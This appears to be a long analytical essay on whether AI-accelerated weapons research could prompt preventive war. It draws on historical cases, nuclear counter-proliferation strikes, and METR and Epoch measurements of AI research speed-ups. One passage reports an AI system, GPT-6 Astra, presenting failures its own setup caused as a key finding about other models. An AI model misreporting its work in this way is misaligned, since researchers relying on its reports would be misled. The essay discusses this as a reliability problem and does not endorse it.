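Copying can still greatly strengthen a state's military. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capability to a strategy of absorbing inventions from elsewhere through purchases, reverse engineering, theft and links with civilian industry. China seems to have benefited greatly from imitation even where it remained behind on the most demanding systems.

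AI could be an exception to the pattern that Gilli and Gilli describe. A thief with an engine blueprint still has most of the work to do, but a stolen AI model is a file that works as well for the thief as for its owner, given enough suitable computers. *Situational Awareness* warns that China could steal American models and start its own rapid research programme. So the lead in AI might be short even if the lead in building what the AI designs is long, though for a simple attack drone both might be short.

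### Weapons that disappointed

In the 1880s a group of French naval thinkers, the Jeune École, argued that swarms of cheap torpedo boats would make expensive battleships obsolete. Some current claims about drones resemble this argument. Navies responded with searchlights, quick-firing guns and a new type of ship built to hunt torpedo boats, the destroyer. Battleships remained the measure of naval power for another half-century. The torpedo took about three decades to become a decisive weapon, and it did so aboard submarines rather than cheap surface boats.

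France went to war in 1870 with an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, which could fire 150 rounds a minute, but according to Weapons and Warfare, French forces never used it very effectively. Germany fired about 3,000 V-2 ballistic missiles from September 1944 without changing the course of the war, although missiles based on the same technology later carried nuclear warheads. The US Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983 to stop nuclear missiles in flight, spent around $30 billion over a decade and deployed no defence.

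In the 1990s, advocates of a "revolution in military affairs" warned that the United States could fall dangerously far behind if it did not remake its forces around new technology (*Putting the digital revolution in context*, Defense News, 2021). The country kept many of its traditional forces and still remained the strongest military power for decades. New technology did change warfare, but much too slowly to make a rival's prospects collapse within two years.

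In 2000 the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon made a more systematic attempt at prediction, judging which of 29 types of military technology would see revolutionary change over the next 20 years. He describes the method in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018). In *A Retrospective* (2018), he found that he had expected the great improvement in computers but had not adequately foreseen the vulnerabilities that came with it. He thinks those vulnerabilities may have been the most consequential development of the period.

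### Using the record to judge an AI programme

A table of famous successes exaggerates how often weapons change the balance. If one promising weapon in five changes it, a list of only the successes makes a new programme look five times as likely to succeed as it is. But advantages that were never tested in war leave little trace, which biases the record the other way. Pruet and colleagues mention that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, and kept it secret for years before others published it.

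The leads of three to four years are close to the threshold in the previous section's fast-shift case, where waiting became the better choice if the threatened state expected to regain its old position within about three and a half years. But a rival's first matching weapon rarely restores its old position. When *Nassau* entered service, Germany had one dreadnought against eight British ships of the new types. A threatened government that expected to follow the same timetable would have some reason to wait if it also expected to survive the interval with its factories and territory intact.

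How fast a state can add weapons is a separate constraint. To get from 100,000 drones to 1 million in about 20 months, the rising state would have to double its fleet every six months. The US atomic stockpile grew almost that fast between 1947 and 1949, but it started from 13 bombs. Prussia and its allies expanded their stock of needle guns from about 270,000 in 1866 to 1.15 million in 1870, doubling it roughly every two years. Drones may be easier to mass-produce than either weapon, but an analyst should want evidence from factories before assuming that a fleet this large could double every six months.

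How much AI would have shortened these programmes depends on which stages took the most time. Faster design would have helped Prussia little in the 1840s, because it already had a working rifle but lacked the factories to make enough of them. It could have helped more with the hydrogen bomb. American scientists needed about 13 months from Truman's decision to find a workable design and another 20 to test it. If AI had made only the design search ten times faster, the whole programme would have taken about 21 months instead of 33.

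People did the research in every row of the table, a limitation that choosing other cases would not fix. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies, such as the electric telegraph and the marine chronometer, have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. AI may be one of these technologies, because it could speed up work on many weapons and their counters at once. They also note that factories first used electricity simply to replace a central source of mechanical power. The larger gains came later, after people learned to organise factories differently. An AI-driven shift could therefore be broader than anything in the table and still take years to arrive. A forecast of a decisive shift within two years needs specific evidence that AI will shorten testing, production and training as well as design.

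## What states did when they feared being overtaken

Governments that expected a rival to grow stronger have often discussed attacking first. Few have done it, and since 1945 there has been no clear case of a preventive attack on a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some of their reasons for holding back would not apply to an AI programme, so those reasons matter as much as how often they held back.

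### Germany in 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its war plan sent most of the army west to beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still moving troops along a sparse railway network. Russia's "Great Programme" of rearmament, due to be complete by 1917, threatened that timetable. It would add nearly half a million men to Russia's peacetime army, and French loans were paying for railways to bring them to the border sooner. Germany could therefore lose its only plan for winning even if its own army did not shrink.

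In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two to three years. He wanted a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. Jagow wrote in his later account of the conversation that he had disagreed. In July, after the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. It declared war on Russia on 1 August, two days after Russia ordered general mobilisation. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, later conceded that it had in a sense been a preventive war.

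Historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains the outbreak of war in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war to win dominance in Europe. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that Germany brought the war about deliberately, mainly because it feared Russia's growth. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), holds the governments of several countries responsible.

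Another interpretation is that Bethmann was gambling. If Russia backed down, Austria-Hungary would win a local war, and if Russia fought, it was better to fight in 1914 than in 1917. This seems the most useful interpretation for judging an AI programme because it doesn't require anyone to have planned a war. On this reading, fear of the future made German leaders accept a risk they might otherwise have avoided in a crisis, which also fits Levy's view that the preventive motive has never been enough on its own to cause a war.

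Moltke may also have overrated Russia. Within weeks of the war's start, a smaller German force destroyed an invading Russian army at Tannenberg. Nobody can check his forecast for 1917, because the war had wrecked the Russian state by then.

### American debates about the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

After 1945 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, and its officials knew the monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could become a threat. American officials had less time to decide than they thought. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

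Most of the serious debate came afterwards. NSC 68, a secret policy review of April 1950, projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954. It considered and rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The review also estimated that an atomic attack would not force a Soviet surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. That September the US Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

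The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) showed that such ideas had reached much higher levels of government. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might grow until the United States had to consider starting a war at the best moment. This is close to Powell's second route to war. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. By the end of that year Eisenhower had approved a policy that rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke one.

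Trachtenberg also argues that the changing balance affected ordinary policy. In 1950 and 1951 American leaders felt weak and avoided escalating the Korean War, but after two years of rearmament they were more willing to escalate it. So the forecast may have affected policy even though no attack followed.

The United States probably never had a time when it could have defeated the Soviet Union quickly and escaped serious retaliation. In 1947 it had far too few atomic bombs to win. By the time it had hundreds, Soviet bombs could reach its European allies. If AI let a state build a large force very quickly, that state might get decisive weapons before its rival could counter them, and it would then have less reason to hold back from attacking.

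### China's bomb, seen from Washington and then from Moscow

President Kennedy was deeply concerned about China getting a nuclear bomb. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options considered included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and Taiwanese saboteurs on the mainland. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the decisions from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

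Some officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter much. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance in Asia, that China would probably use it cautiously, and that an attack would only delay the programme. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. They left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting and of approaching Moscow again. The new approach to Moscow also came to nothing. China exploded its first bomb a month after the advisers' decision.

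American intelligence was poor throughout. In August 1964 analysts saw that the test site was nearly ready but expected no test before the end of the year, because they didn't think China had enough material for a bomb. They were looking for plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant they had misjudged. So even if a president had been determined to strike, the bombs might have hit the wrong buildings.

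In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites, even though China already had the bomb. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river that March. In August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked a State Department contact over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. A journalist with links to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, then raised the idea in a London newspaper. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert.

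China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but its nuclear force was small, had limited range and could not reliably hit Moscow. The Soviet Union could have done China far more damage, but Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and they risked an endless land war against a much larger population. The United States had also made clear that it would not welcome an attack. China agreed to border talks, which began that October.

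Scholars still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack China or only to frighten it into negotiating. Fuhrmann counts the episode as a case in which a state "seriously contemplated" a strike. If Moscow was mostly bluffing, the bluff worked, and nuclear powers have come close to attacking one another even less often than the usual lists suggest.

### Soviet fear of a first strike in 1983

In 1969 the Soviet Union was the stronger side. By the early 1980s its leaders feared they were falling behind the United States and worried about a surprise nuclear attack.

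In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Officers abroad counted, for example, the lit windows in government buildings at night. The KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet strength relative to American strength, which was set at 100. The KGB considered a score of 60 or more safe and one below 40 dangerously weak. The model put the Soviet Union at 45 in 1984, according to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

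Several events in 1983 increased Soviet fears. In March President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. In late September a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. In November, as the United States prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles that could hit Soviet command posts within minutes, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

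The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found no good evidence that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for an attack. The two disagree more about how close the danger came in November than about whether Soviet leaders feared a first strike in those years, and the collection effort is hard to explain without that fear.

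The Soviet leaders responded with alerts, spying and diplomacy. They had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, so they could expect some to survive an American attack. The danger was that a frightened government might mistake an exercise or a computer error for an attack. This resembles Schelling's warning-system problem more than the four-case test.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was officially civilian and under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, was convinced that Iraq would use it to make bombs and destroy Israel. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate.

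Fuhrmann describes two conditions that made Israel's raids in 1981 and 2007 attractive. Iraq had fought Israel in earlier wars, so Israelis could easily imagine Iraq using a nuclear bomb against them. Iraq also depended on a single site, so one raid could cause a long delay.

The raid's long-term results were mixed. France refused to give Iraq's nuclear programme any more help, but the raid also led Iraq to pursue a bomb in secret and with much more determination. Horschig (2024) goes further in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, writing that the attack triggered a weapons programme where none had existed. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and the United States did not know where some of its facilities were.

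In 2007 Israel found a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al Kibar. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be militarily straightforward but refused, because attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the raid itself that September, destroying the reactor before it started operating.

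Syria bulldozed the ruins and said little, and few governments protested. This fits a finding in Horschig (2024), *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, that how outsiders respond depends on whether the victim speaks up. A government considering an attack on a secret AI facility might hope for similar silence, but it probably wouldn't get it after bombing a large data centre, because everyone could see the fire.

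### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Iran was a much harder target. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than news coverage suggested, because Iran's nuclear sites were spread out and some might be hidden, its scientists could rebuild, and it had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States.

Several of these conditions had changed by June 2025. Iran and Israel had struck each other directly in April and October 2024. Israel had badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, the armed groups that many expected to retaliate on Iran's behalf, and had destroyed air defences near Tehran and important nuclear sites. Iran's ally in Syria had fallen. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* describes how these losses left Iran exposed, and suggests that Iranian leaders may have seen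 more uranium enrichment as their best remaining option. Israel's fear was therefore growing at a time when attacking Iran carried unusually little risk.

Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. It bombed nuclear and military sites and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. The United States joined by bombing the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. The Israeli military called the operation "preemptive", but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech suggested preventive self-defence. On the stricter definitions it was mainly a preventive attack, since its stated target was a weapon Iran had not yet built.

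After the ceasefire, Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites. By February 2026 the agency could no longer confirm what had happened to the enriched uranium, although it had found no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. The attack had made the programme harder to observe, which, in Debs and Monteiro's model, gives a worried rival more reason to strike again.

The United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026, while negotiations with Iran were under way. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The US government's stated reasons included Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, the killing of protesters and a wish to change the regime, so the nuclear programme alone does not explain the war. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases and allies. It also blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused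 a global fuel crisis.

Several ceasefires followed, and the last collapsed in July. By 22 July US forces had struck Iran on 12 successive nights, hitting targets such as air defences and drone stores, according to *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026). They struck again in late August, destroying or damaging two launchers on Larak island, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *US forces strike two Iranian launchers*. In early December the US naval blockade and attacks on shipping were continuing. President Trump warned that strikes could resume without a lasting agreement, according to *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue* (The Jerusalem Post).

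Experts told Ynet that, five months into the war, Iran might still have had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (*Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). The attacks badly damaged the main sites, so they probably delayed an Iranian bomb. But the US Defense Department put its military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, and the threat that had justified the first attack remained. A government considering a "limited" attack on a rival's AI programme should probably allow for a similar result, where it must either keep striking or accept a more hostile rival that has learned to hide its work.

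### How often states considered an attack, and how often they made one

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a non-nuclear state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. For a case to count as serious consideration, a leader had to authorise an attack that never took place, a government had to ask another for help with one, or a leader or cabinet-level official had to argue for one in private. Fuhrmann's later survey adds cases in which the target already had nuclear weapons. It describes ten pairs of states in which one considered attacking and held back:

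| Possible attacker | Target | When | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | 1950s | Yes | Eisenhower's policy rejected preventive war |
| United States | China | Early 1960s | No | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Not yet, or only just | Egypt did not carry out its plans |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Yes | Border talks |
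| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No | The United States declined to help |
| Libya | Israel | 1981 | Yes | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No | India called off one approved raid at the last minute |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | It had tested a device | Pakistan held back |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No | South Korea held back |
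| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Unclear | A diplomatic agreement |

States bombed nuclear sites more than a dozen times between 1941 and Fuhrmann's survey, mostly during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran, which adds two more pairs of states. In total, one state held back from attacking the other in ten pairs and attacked in four. None of the states attacked had nuclear weapons.

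These numbers understate how often governments discuss attacks, because records of such discussions can stay secret for decades. They also leave out most covert action. Horschig counts 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, seven of them in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. Georgia Tech reports nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop a rival's weapons programme.

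Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks on nuclear programmes. States accepted substantial costs if they thought a particular rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. Fuhrmann's survey nevertheless lists expected military costs as one reason the United States did not attack the Chinese and North Korean programmes, and fear of condemnation as one reason India did not attack Pakistan's. Costs can decide individual cases without producing a clear statistical pattern. The 2009 results cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show that a government would ignore the risk of nuclear retaliation.

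### Applying these cases to an AI programme

The evidence on nuclear-armed targets is thin. Only three of the ten pairs clearly involve one, and Libya could hardly have attacked Israel without help. If each of the three had had a 50% chance of ending in an attack, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that none did. So the record doesn't rule out a fairly high risk in some future case.

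Luck and good management may explain part of the record too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the superpowers' smaller conflicts never became a direct war because leaders managed a continuously high risk, sometimes barely. They had hours to decide, ways to communicate and a shared sense of which actions might bring a nuclear response. Faster weapons or automated decisions could reduce that time.

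Nuclear-armed governments have also accepted great danger to stop a change in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, though they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. During the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave the Soviet Union time to back down. Missiles can be photographed and shipped home, but it is harder to say what a state could remove to show that it had given up an advantage in AI.

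In many of these cases, the would-be attacker was also much stronger than its target. A bargaining model in *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* suggests that this pattern is not a coincidence, because preventive conflict in the model becomes more likely when the two sides start out more unequal. A rising state that is about to reach equality is not especially dangerous in the model. If the result holds for drones, the threatened state in the invented example may be most tempted to attack while it still has a large lead. That conflicts with the earlier calculation, which placed the dangerous moment shortly before the rising state overtook its rival. The calculation kept the cost of war fixed, whereas in the model the cost can depend on the initial balance, which seems more realistic for a conventional war. Nuclear weapons on both sides could make even a very unequal war too costly.

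No government in these cases believed that its nuclear deterrent was about to disappear. The United States in the early 1950s expected its arsenal to keep growing. The Soviet Union was far ahead of China in 1969, and in 1983 it feared a surprise attack but still had missile submarines at sea. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within two years would have a much stronger reason to act, and there is no direct historical evidence of what it would do.

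## Estimating how much AI shortens weapons research

Figures for AI's effect on research are usually multiples, such as ten times faster or eight times more code. A government worried about a rival needs to know when the rival's new weapon could be ready. To estimate that date from a multiple, an analyst has to know how much of the weapons programme AI would speed up.

A weapons programme consists roughly of thinking work, physical testing, and approval or contracting. AI mainly speeds up the thinking work, which includes design, software, calculation and interpreting results. In physical testing, engineers build prototypes and then fly, fire or break them. Approval and contracting involve waiting for a budget, a signature or a supplier.

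### A ten-year programme

Suppose the rising state wants a new kind of attack drone that would normally take ten years to develop. Thinking takes six of those years, testing three and approval one, and the stages follow one another. The new length of the programme is:

**T × ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)**

T is the programme's original length, f is the share of it that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the programme takes 10 × (0.4 + 0.06), or 4.6 years.

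| Assumption | Thinking | Testing | Approval | Total years | Ready if begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | January 2037 |
| Thinking twice as fast | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | January 2034 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 4.6 | August 2031 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | January 2031 |
| Simulation replaces testing, and both are ten times faster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.9 | November 2028 |

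"Ready" here means that factories could start making the drone, so the time needed to build a large fleet comes on top.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale applies Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, to military research. Even infinitely capable AI could speed up a programme only so far, because people could not run experiments fast enough to keep it supplied with results.

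Once AI has made the thinking fast, further gains in AI shorten weapons research only a little. Speeding up the thinking a hundredfold instead of tenfold would save the drone programme about half a year, while cutting testing time by a fifth would save slightly more. An analyst who has to choose between studying the rival's AI models and its test ranges may therefore learn more from the ranges.

The same limit shrinks the lead that better AI can give, because both states would still have to spend four years on testing and approval. If the threatened state began an identical programme on the same day without AI, it would finish 5.4 years after the rising state. With AI that made its thinking only three times faster, it would finish in six years, 1.4 years behind.

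The time AI saves also depends on how far along a programme is. A programme that has already finished its design work in 2027 has four years left with or without AI. New programmes have the most to gain, and rivals know the least about them.

Real stages overlap, which the formula ignores. Engineers design, test, find a fault and design again. If the three years of testing consist of six rounds of six months, AI that found two rounds' worth of faults in advance would save a year without making any single test faster. AI could also produce more designs than the test range can handle, and the extra designs would have to wait.

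The 1.9-year case depends on trusting simulation almost completely. That seems more plausible for a variant of a familiar drone, where engineers can check the simulation against years of flight records, than for a weapon that relies on poorly understood physics. A simulation also can't include a jammer that the rival has kept secret.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best measurements of AI speeding up research come from AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked for eleven weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 staff.

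METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Growth in scores on an index of many benchmarks gave 1.9, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

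Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. METR did report finding no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. But someone estimating how much AI shortens a weapons programme would have found the details of what slows research more useful than the headline figure.

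A doubling of progress probably required a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts that speed-up at very roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

1. AI models improve through better algorithms and through larger training runs. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times faster to double overall progress.
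2. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If computing and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more effort, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

So researchers who work ten times faster may produce only twice the progress, even in a field where the experiments run on computers. The invented drone programme finishes 2.2 times faster when thinking is ten times faster. The two figures are close by coincidence, but both are well below ten because the experiments don't speed up along with the researchers.

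Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, with better AI speeding up work on its successor. An analyst can allow for this by letting the speed of thinking rise during the programme. Suppose it starts at twice the unaided speed and doubles every year. The drone's six years of thinking then take about 1.6 years, and the whole programme takes 5.6. If the speed doubles every three months, the programme takes 4.8 years. However fast AI improves, the four years of testing and approval remain unless the AI also finds a way to do without them.

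New models can change the estimate within months. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it shows only the gain from the older model to the newer one, on a single task with an easily measured result.

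### Where models still fail at research

Weapons research includes plenty of work that has no clear score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

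*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If an AI made the same kind of mistake with a drone trial, engineers might redesign a part that worked. One wasted six-month test round would cancel almost all the time saved by making the thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten.

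Models are also weak at coming up with new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

These results are compatible with METR's. Epoch tested models working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers work alongside their models and can throw out bad results. A weapons programme would presumably do the same, but checking takes time. If checking a piece of work takes engineers a fifth as long as doing it once did, thinking can become at most five times faster, and the drone takes at least 5.2 years. An analyst should therefore ask how much of the AI's output people still have to review.

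Evidence on hardware design is thinner. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including 3D modelling, computer-aided design and architecture, and human judges compare their work with a paid professional's. The best agent originally completed 2.5% of projects well enough for a client to accept. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. That is a fast rise, but many of the projects have little to do with engineering.

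Pimpale thinks current models are poor at hardware design because they reason badly about physical objects. He attributes this to a lack of training data, since people rarely write down how they handle everyday objects. He expects AI companies to collect the data once it is worth paying for. If he is right, the weakness may be gone before a ten-year programme ends.

### How much of the work is thinking?

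The 60% in the drone programme is invented. For a real programme, company accounts offer a rough substitute. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, breaks down the spending of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus test facilities, propellant and hardware |
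| Selling, general and administrative costs | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts and compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, manufacturing engineers, materials and components |

The shares add up to about 100%, so research and administration together must make up about half of one company's spending and about 70% of the other's. If AI made research and administration ten times cheaper and changed nothing else, the first company's total costs would fall by about 45% and the second's by about 63%.

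That is well short of the tenfold reduction in military costs that Pimpale thinks AI could bring by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction means cutting costs by 90%, so his forecast also requires large savings in manufacturing and bought-in parts. To show why some savings are likely there, he gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. A star tracker can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, spread over very few units. AI could cut the research cost, but someone would still have to test the device. The savings per unit would also be smaller for a mass-produced attack drone, because its research costs are spread over far more units.

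The share of a programme's budget spent on a task is a poor guide to the share of time the task takes. A cheap test can take four months, while the engineering team waiting for it costs millions. To estimate when a programme will finish, an analyst needs its schedule. The accounts are useful mainly when no schedule is available.

### Testing and approval in real weapons programmes

No weapons laboratory seems to have published anything comparable to METR's assessment, and much of the public evidence about military programmes is about delays. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the average time and cost of fielding a major US weapon have grown significantly over the past 15 years. Engineers' software improved greatly over the same period, which shows that better tools for thinking don't guarantee shorter programmes.

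In its report card, the Reagan Foundation (2026) likewise blames poor public-sector coordination, funding and procurement for holding back American military technology. AI might write procurement paperwork in an afternoon, but it can't make a legislature vote on the budget sooner.

For some programmes, administrative reform could matter as much as AI. Another ten-year programme might involve three years of thinking, three of testing and four of waiting for approval and money. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, the programme would take 7.3 years. A government that used no AI but reduced the waiting to one year would finish in seven.

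Governments can choose to shorten the waiting, and some are trying to. In the United States, spending through agreements that avoid the slower, traditional contracting process grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2025, according to the consultancy BCG. These figures don't measure how much time the agreements save.

War can shorten all the stages at once, as the faster development cycles in Ukraine suggest. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that American procurement cannot keep pace with China, which adapts by drawing on civilian industry, or Russia, which adapts by trying things in battle. The same AI model might therefore save one state far more time than another. A rising state that already buys weapons quickly and tests them in combat would spend less of its schedule on the stages that AI can't shorten.

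Forecasts from inside a programme deserve particular suspicion. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives several reasons why such American forecasts tend to be too optimistic. People underestimate how long projects take, the armed services compete with one another, and programme managers exaggerate to win funding. A promise that AI will halve a schedule may reflect all three problems. It might also alarm a foreign intelligence service that doesn't know how much to discount it.

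### Codebreaking needs no factory

Research in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, is almost entirely thinking. A researcher can test an attack on a computer and use it without building anything. If thinking makes up 98% of a project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes about 8.5 times as fast.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate to become a US standard. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Key strength is usually measured in bits, and each bit removed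 halves the attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery exposed no one's secrets. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), so publishing the attack ended any advantage it might have given. A state that found a similar weakness in a system its rival relied on would have good reason to keep it secret.

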